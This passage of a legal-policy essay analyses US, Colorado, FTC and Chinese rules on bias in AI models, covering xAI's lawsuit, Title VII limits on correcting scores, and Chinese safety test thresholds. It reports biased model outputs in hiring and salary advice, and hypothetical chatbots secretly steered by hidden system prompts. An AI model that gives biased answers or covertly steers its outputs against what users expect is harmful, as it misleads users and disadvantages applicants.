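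The act did not cover stereotyped stories. It probably did not cover the biased salary advice that Born and colleagues found either, because the chatbot advises the candidate and the employer decides the pay. An employer who pasted CVs into Grok and asked for a ranking would have had all the duties of a deployer. xAI's duty of care extended only to the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system, so it depended largely on whether xAI offered Grok for decisions such as hiring. The only duty that applied to every consumer chatbot was to disclose that it was an AI system, unless this was obvious.

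### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list its four theories: that the act violates free speech, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague, and denies people the equal protection of the laws. Weiser's office declined to comment, according to HR Dive, and the court suspended the deadlines 18 days after xAI sued. Colorado therefore hasn't had to answer in court, and its likely replies have to come from the act itself, earlier rulings and the arguments of other states.

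The commerce argument is that Colorado was regulating companies elsewhere, since a developer can't easily build a separate model for one state. Pork producers faced a similar difficulty, but in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Colorado's act treated local and outside developers alike and protected only Colorado residents. xAI could still argue that the burden on commerce clearly outweighs the local benefit, but challengers seldom win on that ground.

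The vagueness argument has more practical force. Courts have applied the "reasonable care" standard in accident law for centuries, but nobody had applied it to language models, and the act didn't specify how large a gap between groups a developer could tolerate. A developer might reasonably ask, for instance, whether it should have foreseen the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks produced by adding details about the employer. However, the attorney general could have answered such questions through rules, and courts generally tolerate more uncertainty in a business regulation with civil penalties than in a criminal law.

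### Whether a model's output is protected speech

xAI's free speech argument is the most far-reaching. Its complaint says that xAI is pursuing "objective truth" and that Colorado wants to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company regards developing a model as an "expressive act", and says it would have to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views on fairness and race. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI also objects to the disclosures as compelled speech.

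xAI relies on two Supreme Court cases. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not use its discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Everyone in that case agreed that the websites would express the designer's own message. It is much harder to say what message xAI expresses when Grok gives a job applicant 71 points out of 100.

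The other case, Moody v. NetChoice (2024), concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media platforms remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. This helps xAI, because choosing Grok's training data and instructions resembles editing. But the Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

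Moody also makes it difficult to strike down a whole law. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Colorado's act mostly covered decisions about loans, jobs and housing, so showing that some of Grok's answers are speech would not be nearly enough for xAI to meet that test.

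Later rulings have left the main question open. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. Cooper and colleagues report that a California court refused to block a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and that xAI had appealed by April 2026. In September 2026, xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court mainly cited xAI's delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and xAI appealed that ruling too.

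The answer probably depends on how people use the output. A user who asks for a story has a right to read it, and the developer's decisions about how the chatbot writes are at least partly editorial, so a law that punished stereotyped stories would face serious constitutional problems. Rejecting a job applicant is different. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A biased score from a screening tool is closer to that sign than to the wedding websites that the Court treated as protected speech in 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023).

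xAI has a better case against some of the disclosures. States can usually make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, such as the kind of data in a model. But the 2024 act also told developers to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination, which invites them to take a position on what discrimination is. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Colorado, though it shows how xAI might win on this point.

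Colorado could reply that its act excluded any obligation that would infringe freedom of speech. This defence is weak because developers could not tell from the disclaimer which duties they still had. But if everything Grok writes is xAI's own expression, as its theory holds, it is harder for the company to treat the antisemitic posts of July 2025 as a fault in old code.

### Whether the act compelled or permitted discrimination

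On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit, relying only on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It argued that Colorado forced companies to discriminate by race and sex to even out results, because it held them responsible for unintentional disparate impact. It also argued that the exception for diversity let companies discriminate openly.

The first claim depends on how a company would comply. A duty to reduce a disparity would require discrimination if the only way to do so were to add points to some people's scores. But a company can often reduce a disparity without giving any applicant extra points for race, by making its model ignore names, dropping a test that doesn't predict performance, or correcting bad data. The act also covered only unlawful impacts, so a company could keep a requirement that the job needed.

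The Justice Department's worry is still reasonable. A company that can't easily prove that its test is necessary may find it cheaper to manipulate the numbers until no disparity remains. The Supreme Court acknowledged this danger in Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015) but still upheld disparate-impact claims under federal housing law. It addressed the danger by requiring plaintiffs to show that a specific policy caused the disparity and by warning against remedies that amount to racial quotas.

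In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had made a related complaint that the act forces models to produce "false results". A rule that made a model report equal numbers of male and female nurses would do that. It is hard to see how the complaint applies when a model gives different scores to two CVs that are identical except for the name. At least one of the scores is already wrong, and correcting it makes the result more accurate.

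The second claim is stronger. Suppose one company used software to show a job advertisement only to women, in order to increase diversity, and another showed the advertisement only to men for some other reason. The act would have excused the first company from liability for algorithmic discrimination, but not the second. A state needs a very good justification to withhold its protection from people based on their race or sex, and since Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), a general interest in diversity is unlikely to be enough for race.

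Colorado could reply that the exception removed liability under one state act but left federal and state discrimination law in force, so it didn't authorise anything those laws prohibited. It could also reply that the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states rather than companies. Under Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), a private decision is normally a state's responsibility only if the state coerced or significantly encouraged it. Both replies are serious, but the legislature could have avoided the argument by limiting the exception to outreach that excludes nobody.

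### When correction is itself discrimination

An employer that corrects its own software also takes a legal risk. The leading case is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the captain's exam, 64 per cent of White candidates passed, compared with 37.5 per cent of Black and Hispanic candidates. The ratio, 0.59, fell far short of the four-fifths guideline. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them White, sued the city.

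They won five to four. The Supreme Court held that the city had treated them differently because of race when it discarded the results. An employer may discard results for racial reasons only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates is not enough by itself. The employer also needs strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that the employer had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

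The Court added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The timing matters because candidates who have studied for an exam and passed it have a claim to the result. Before any applications arrive, nobody has a similar claim to the use of a particular screening model.

Congress had already prohibited the most direct correction, which is to adjust scores by group. Government employment offices used to convert test scores into percentiles within each racial group, so a Black and a White applicant who gave the same answers could receive different results. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for accurate corrections. An employer that added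 0.30 points to every Black man's score to cancel the gap that An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably violate it, assuming the screening counts as an employment test.

A less discriminatory model avoids this problem. Suppose an employer compares two models that are equally good at predicting who will do the job well. Out of 100 White and 100 Black applicants, the first model passes 45 White and 30 Black applicants, and the second passes 40 and 35. Both pass 75 people, but the ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is 0.67 for the first model and 0.88 for the second. If the employer picks the second model before screening anyone, the same rule applies to everyone and no applicant's race changes their own score.

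| Correction | Does race change an applicant's own score or cut-off? | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Add points for one group | Yes | Prohibited |
| Use a lower cut-off for one group | Yes | Prohibited |
| Discard results after seeing the totals | No, but successful applicants lose them because of race | Prohibited without a strong basis in evidence |
| Choose the less discriminatory of two equally valid models in advance | No | Probably lawful |
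| Edit the model so that names have no effect | No | Probably lawful, but largely untested |

The last two methods still carry some risk, because the employer considers race when it compares the totals. Concurring in Ricci, Justice Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law may conflict with equal protection, since it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that taking race into account while removing an unfair feature from a model is not automatically discrimination. A federal appeals court took a similar view of a Virginia school that changed its admissions criteria partly to admit a more diverse class, without considering any applicant's race, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

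Kim's position seems right when the correction makes a model ignore race. Karvonen and Marks needed information about race to design their edit, but they applied the same edit to every applicant, and it often protected White applicants. Anyone who accepts the Justice Department's principle should want employers to make that correction.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government held a different view until recently. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by a group of agencies, warned that automated systems could discriminate because of unrepresentative data or mistaken assumptions about how people would use them. It cited Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidance on how hiring software could produce a disparate impact.

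On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Attorney General to consider whether state laws imposing this liability were unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law. The intervention in Colorado a year later carried out that instruction. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further with its opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. In July a federal proposal also criticised Colorado's 2024 act, but on the theory that steering a model's outputs deceives consumers (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*; see the next section).

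Fourteen state attorneys general, not including Colorado's, responded in September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" for removing unjustified barriers and exposing disguised intentional discrimination. They also argue that neither the President nor a federal agency can change a law passed by Congress through an order or memorandum.

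The attorneys general are right about the President's powers, and rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII even if federal agencies don't help them. But this doesn't answer the other half of the federal argument, that disparate-impact liability violates equal protection. If the Supreme Court agreed, the state laws the attorneys general rely on would also be at risk. In the meantime, the safest course for an employer is a correction that is lawful on either view, such as removing the effect of names.

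Texas avoided the dispute by making its law depend on intent. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

The Texas act's intent requirement is clear and gives companies no reason to aim for quotas, but it doesn't cover most of the bias in language models. Nobody at Mistral or Meta seems to have intended a careers page to change which applicants a model preferred. Even an employer that discovered such a bias and kept using the software might not be liable, because the Supreme Court has held in constitutional cases that intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. The act therefore gives employers little reason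 to run a name-swap test, though Title VII still gives them one as long as disparate-impact claims survive.

### The 2026 replacement

Colorado's governor signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the bill had broad bipartisan support. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 act since its passage and had already postponed its start to 30 June 2026, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the change. The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

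| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Risks that developers must disclose to deployers | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Notice that a company uses the system | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
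| Exception for widening a pool | Yes | No |

The legislature left discrimination itself to existing law. The new act confirms that people can sue developers and deployers under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and divides liability between them according to fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This sensibly answers the question of vendor liability that Mobley v. Workday raises under federal law. The new act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a large vendor can't use them to shift its liability to its customers (Holland & Knight, 2026).

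The new act is also clearer about chatbots. It excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in them. The 2024 exclusion required a policy against discriminatory content. Because the new one restricts how people use the output rather than its content, xAI has much less to object to on free speech grounds.

But the new act also excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer. If a model summarises CVs without scoring or ranking them, the employer may not have to tell applicants about it, even though the applicant's name can change the evaluation in such a summary.

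The bigger loss is that companies no longer have to look for bias. A developer that must disclose only the risks it knows about can keep its disclosures short by not testing. The right to human review is a poor substitute. The act requires a trained reviewer who examines the evidence and doesn't default to the system's output, which is a good safeguard against the behavior seen in the experiment where people copied a biased AI's recommendations. But review starts only when a rejected person asks for it, so it won't reveal a pattern across many decisions. A duty to run name-swap tests would have cost less than the yearly assessments and been much less open to the Justice Department's objections than a duty to even out results.

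### Where the lawsuit stands

The new act removed the duty of care against disparate impact and the exception for diversity, which were the main targets of the equal protection claim, but the case has continued. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April with the agreement of both sides, bars the attorney general from investigating or punishing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. Nothing in the order limits it to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also treats it as a general pause, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI.

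xAI doesn't have to request the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The act gives him until 1 January 2027 to adopt the rules on explanations and human review. If he takes until that day, xAI has until 29 January to file, and may amend its complaint to attack the new act.

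Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the lawsuit could delay the new act's start. The existing order postpones only enforcement, so companies will have duties from 1 January that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. The old act's repeal also takes effect on 1 January, so its duties seem to have applied on paper since 30 June 2026. In the meantime, a rejected applicant can still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which the order doesn't affect.

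## The US Federal Trade Commission's proposal to treat hidden steering as deception

On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Colorado replaced its anti-discrimination act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a different way to challenge state laws on bias. It argued that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers an AI system towards an aim they didn't ask for, even when a state law requires the steering. Under this theory, a developer could be liable for correcting a bias without telling its users. It therefore matters whether the correction made the model's answers more or less accurate.

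### What the FTC proposed

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that companies have advertised their systems, explicitly or by implication, as aiming for the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers reasonably expect accurate answers that serve consumers' own purposes. If a company deliberately designs its system to serve some other purpose and doesn't disclose it, the FTC thinks the company may be deceiving consumers.

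*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes one of the FTC's examples, a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices". The proposal would treat this as deception whether the company wanted to promote its own politics, avoid bad publicity or comply with a law like Colorado's.

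According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that false answers caused by the limits of the technology are not deceptive in themselves, though a company could still deceive people about how often such errors occur.

A company may avoid liability by telling users what aims it set for its model. The notice has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The FTC also claims that federal law implicitly preempts, or overrides, any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

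The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July. Its notice in the Federal Register gives no effective date, and there is no sign yet of a final version. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads Section 5, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

### The two executive orders

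The idea began with the government's own purchases. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying language models that sacrifice "truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". As an example, Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. He was clearly referring to Google's Gemini, though he didn't name the company.

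The order sets two principles for models that the government buys. The models should be truthful about facts, and they should be neutral between ideologies unless the user asks for a judgement or can readily see that the model is making one. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance for agencies on applying these principles, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

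In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the order names the ideas it targets, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. They accept that the government may be entitled to such preferences as a customer, but object to imposing them on products that private companies sell to everyone else.

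In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, Trump directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", and he cited Colorado's 2024 act as an example. As Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes, the FTC had 90 days. It missed that deadline by nearly four months, and by then Colorado had repealed the act. The FTC argued that the replacement law raises similar concerns, because a developer might still be liable when its customers discriminate.

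### The test for deception

Since 1983 the FTC has treated a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it is material. It is material if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC has already applied this test to AI products. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado over the claimed accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. In a case that ended in January 2025, it objected that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. Each company had made a specific, checkable claim.

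The new theory depends mainly on implied claims, which are harder to prove. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, sets out the agency's own rules in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). If an implied claim isn't clear from an advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers take the advertisement to make that claim. It must also take special care to show that some implied claims are material. It doesn't treat vague boasts as promises, because consumers don't take them seriously. Sayyed puts several slogans that the FTC quotes in this category, including "Like an expert in your pocket".

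### A résumé ranker that scored women lower

Suppose a company sells employers a model that, according to its advertisements, ranks applicants by their qualifications. The company discovers that the model scores women five points lower than equally qualified men. It retrains the model so that signs of an applicant's sex no longer affect the score, and tells nobody. With four invented applicants, the scores might be:

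| Applicant | Score the qualifications deserve | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 82 | 77 | 82 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Carla | 79 | 74 | 79 |
| David | 78 | 78 | 78 |

An employer that interviews the top two applicants should see Ana and Ben, but the uncorrected model sends it Ben and David. Of the six possible pairs among the four applicants, the uncorrected model puts three in the wrong order, while the corrected model orders all six correctly.

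The advertisement is an express representation, and it is material because the employer pays for the ranking. It was misleading before the correction, but the correction makes the claim true, so not disclosing the correction deceives nobody. The company would run a greater risk if it knew about the bias, left it alone and kept advertising. EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre, makes the same argument about state AI laws in general, saying that obeying them is not deceptive and that much of the conduct they regulate is more likely to be deceptive.

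The meaning of "accuracy" is clear here because the table includes the score each applicant deserves. Real employers don't have those scores. They may have managers' ratings of earlier applicants, and the managers may have marked women down too. If the managers took off the same five points, their ratings would match the uncorrected scores. Measured against those ratings, the uncorrected model would get all six pairs right and the corrected one only three, so the correction would appear to halve the model's accuracy.

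An employer can partly avoid this trap by comparing the rankings with something the managers didn't control, such as how much work people completed after they were hired. It can also run a name-swap test, which needs no record of past decisions.

### Whether correcting bias lowers accuracy

Critics accuse the FTC of assuming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. One of them, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that more than a decade of research contradicts this assumption.

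The accusation goes too far, since the FTC objects to companies' hidden aims, not to every correction. But it is partly right about what the FTC wrote on Colorado, which treats a duty to avoid disparate impact as pressure to steer outputs away from what users expect. A company can sometimes meet that duty by making its outputs more accurate, as the seller of the ranker did.

Other corrections do reduce accuracy. If a hiring model ignored a licence the job requires so that men and women passed at equal rates, it would send the employer people who can't legally do the work. The research on difference awareness found that instructions against bias can also make a chatbot deny true statistics. If a company sold either system as accurate and hid the change, the FTC would have a good case.

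A change can also make a model slightly worse in one respect and much better in another. For example, the edit by Karvonen and Marks nearly removed the gaps in hiring decisions but made one model slightly worse at a general-knowledge exam. An employer that bought the model to screen applicants would probably consider it improved, but someone who used it to answer quiz questions would not.

The FTC needs a measurement on the task the company advertised to show that correcting a bias made the model less accurate, and the company needs one to claim that the correction made it more accurate.

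### A chatbot told to show equal numbers of men and women

Suppose a company uses a hidden system prompt to instruct its chatbot to show equal numbers of men and women in every job. Whether this misleads users depends on what they ask.

A student asks what share of American software developers are women. The correct answer is about 20 per cent. If the instruction leads the chatbot to answer "half", the FTC's theory fits well, because the answer is false and matters to anyone who relies on it.

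Suppose an economist asks for a thousand invented developer profiles to test a model of the labour market. Because the profiles are invented, no single one can be false, but the economist reasonably expects the group to resemble the workforce, and including 500 women would distort the results. The FTC's deception theory also fits this case, although the agency would have to show that the request made the economist's purpose clear.

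If a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene with ten software developers and it makes five of them women, there is no accurate number to compare that with. To treat the result as deceptive, the FTC would need evidence that reasonable users expect a particular share of women. Its main evidence about users is an AI developer's finding that they accept over 90 per cent of answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on chatbots but, as Sayyed points out, it doesn't show what they think the developer trained the chatbot to do.

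The novelist might still care about the instruction. Sayyed accepts that consumers may want to know whether a system is answering their question or advancing a hidden agenda. Someone who strongly dislikes the company's aim might switch to another chatbot even if the scene contained nothing false. The FTC should test this with a survey before it calls the omission material.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and argue that accuracy makes no sense as a measure of a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. They think accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled scans, and a less clear one for a program that evaluates job applications. A chatbot's individual statements can be true or false, but it always has many acceptable ways to answer. There is also no unaltered model to return to, because developers have to make choices about a model's behaviour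 before it is useful. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.

The FTC's proposal has a serious problem, because it could discourage cautious companies from correcting accidental biases. In the profiles that Van der Linden and colleagues collected, Gemini's share of women among software developers was 65 percentage points too high. An instruction to show equal numbers would have reduced the error to 30 points. But because the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, that instruction could expose the company to liability, while the larger error, which arose by accident in training, probably would not. The FTC could avoid this problem by comparing a corrected model with the same model before the correction, rather than with an ideal of neutrality.

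### What a company would have to disclose

The chatbot's company could tell users, "Unless you ask otherwise, this chatbot shows equal numbers of men and women in every job." This notice is short and factual, and it lets the economist ask for something else. If it appears where people type their requests, users would probably have little ground to complain of a hidden aim in how the chatbot portrays fictional characters. The notice would be a poor excuse for the false statistic, which the company should correct.

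The FTC seems to want a broader notice. Steptoe quotes the agency's example of a notice that a system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request". The seller of the résumé ranker could not truthfully publish that sentence, because the ranker's correction serves the employer's own objective.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that such a notice would force a company to confess that it put ideology before accuracy. They would rather have developers publish facts, such as the sources of their training data or the system prompt. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 per cent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Publishing the prompt would reveal the instruction about men and women, but not a preference that came from training. A company would have to publish test results to reveal that preference.

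### Whether the FTC should judge objectivity

The FTC's case is strongest from the user's point of view, because users can't see a system prompt and one answer seldom reveals a pattern. If a company advertised a neutral assistant and secretly told it to favour one political party, most users would never find out. Users also can't easily evaluate salary advice that varies with their names, although Sayyed thinks many chatbots are cheap, often used and easy to evaluate, and notes that the FTC is normally slower to act on such products.

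Some commenters accepted parts of this case. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say and value accurate answers, but rejected the FTC's reasoning and its reading of the law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) was among the most favourable policy groups. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) welcomes the draft as "an important step", but FDD's concern is foreign propaganda. FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government, and it does not defend the FTC's position on correcting bias.

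Free-market groups were divided over the proposal or opposed to it, even though it challenges state regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the FTC is right to draw attention to free speech problems in state laws, but urges it to use Section 5 with restraint. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, agree that Colorado overstepped and that companies can't build a different chatbot for every state. But they distinguish between a state that orders a developer to adopt an ideology and a developer that chooses one. They compare chatbots to video games, whose makers don't have to announce their political values before a sale.

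Purnell and Thierer also argue that the FTC could enforce its policy only by comparing a company's stated ideology with its code and outputs. But if a company advertised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions, one internal document could prove the claim false, and nobody would have to decide which answers were biased. The argument is much stronger when the company has promised only to be "truth-seeking".

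*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, shows how unusual it would be for the FTC to enforce such a promise. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised facts without "prejudice or bias of any kind". In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. Szóka and colleagues do accept that a chatbot could deceive people if it recommended a product because of a hidden payment, and that a publisher could if it promised its book would prevent disease.

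These precedents fit the novelist's chatbot better than the résumé ranker. An employer uses a score of 77 to decide whom to interview, rather than reading it for ideas, and can test whether the score does what the seller claimed.

Civil liberties groups reached a similar conclusion about chatbots. The ACLU (2026) emphasises that people use AI to create art, satire and parody on public issues. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent warning about their bias. They add that a later commission could use the same power against what a model writes about climate science or vaccines. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urge the FTC to withdraw the draft.

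The FTC also applies its principle unevenly. Its examples of improper aims include "equity" and the avoidance of disparate impact, while Sayyed points to a footnote that exempts refusals for cybersecurity and certain other reasons. He argues that a refusal also frustrates what the user wants, so steering and refusals should either both require disclosure or neither should, unless consumers expect one and not the other. It is reasonable to distinguish them because a user can see a refusal but not a steered answer, but that distinction has nothing to do with equity and would apply equally to a company that secretly steered its chatbot to the right.

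### Whether the FTC can override state laws

The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. Courts find that a state law conflicts with federal law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Sayyed notes that deception depends on a mismatch between what a company tells people and what its product does. A company can therefore comply with both laws by changing its model as a state requires and telling users about the change, which the FTC's proposal allows.

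The International Center for Law & Economics agrees that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the FTC hasn't identified any state law that requires deception. Arnold & Porter suggest the agency could respond that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle because they push developers to make changes that are hard to explain fully to users. This is possible, but making a notice difficult to write is not the same as legally requiring developers to hide something.

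A policy statement is also a poor way to override state law. Sayyed explains that the FTC would have to conduct a formal rulemaking, with hearings and evidence, to create a binding duty for the whole industry. Courts give little weight to an agency's opinion on preemption if the agency skips that process, and they decide for themselves what Section 5 means.

Only an unusual state law would conflict with the federal ban on deception. If a state required every chatbot to report that half of all software developers are women, and barred companies from telling users about the requirement, companies would have to break either the state law or the federal one. A state law that requires employers to score equally qualified men and women alike creates no such conflict.

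## China and the European Union: two laws that order bias correction

China has required companies to correct bias in their models since August 2023, and the European Union will do so from December 2027. Americans are still arguing about whether a government may require this. China's rules apply to what a public chatbot writes, whatever people use it for, while the EU's apply mainly when an organisation uses AI in certain decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview.

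### The Chinese duty to prevent discrimination

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies must take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, train and improve models, and provide the service. The listed grounds of discrimination are race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health.

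This duty covers nearly every point at which a developer can correct a model, but the measures don't define "discrimination" or "effective". A company can't tell from the text whether a chatbot that jokes about greedy lawyers is discriminating by profession.

After release, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and report the matter to the authorities. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

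### How companies test for discriminatory content

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, quantifies the duty. It lists 31 risks. Nine are kinds of discrimination that largely match the grounds in the measures. Another eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, violence and pornography. The rest concern matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable answers.

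| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

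The company writes the questions itself. For the third test, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each kind of discrimination and each risk under socialist core values. It must update the bank every month.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, which makes it a weak safeguard against any one of them. Suppose a company's question bank has 2,000 questions, of which 50 are about gender. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these, and a model that gave a sexist answer to every one could still score 97.5 per cent. If all nine kinds of discrimination had 50 questions each, the sample would contain about 225 questions on discrimination. The model could fail 100 of them, or 44 per cent, and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

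The test also assesses each answer separately, so the standard tests for discriminatory statements but hardly at all for bias. It would flag a chatbot that wrote that women are too emotional for surgery, but not one that made every nurse in a thousand stories a woman or advised women to ask for lower salaries than men, because each of those answers looks acceptable by itself.

Another requirement could reinforce stereotypes. Companies must bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". If most people think of nurses as women, a model that portrays nurses as women conforms to mainstream perception.

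### Enforcement and political content

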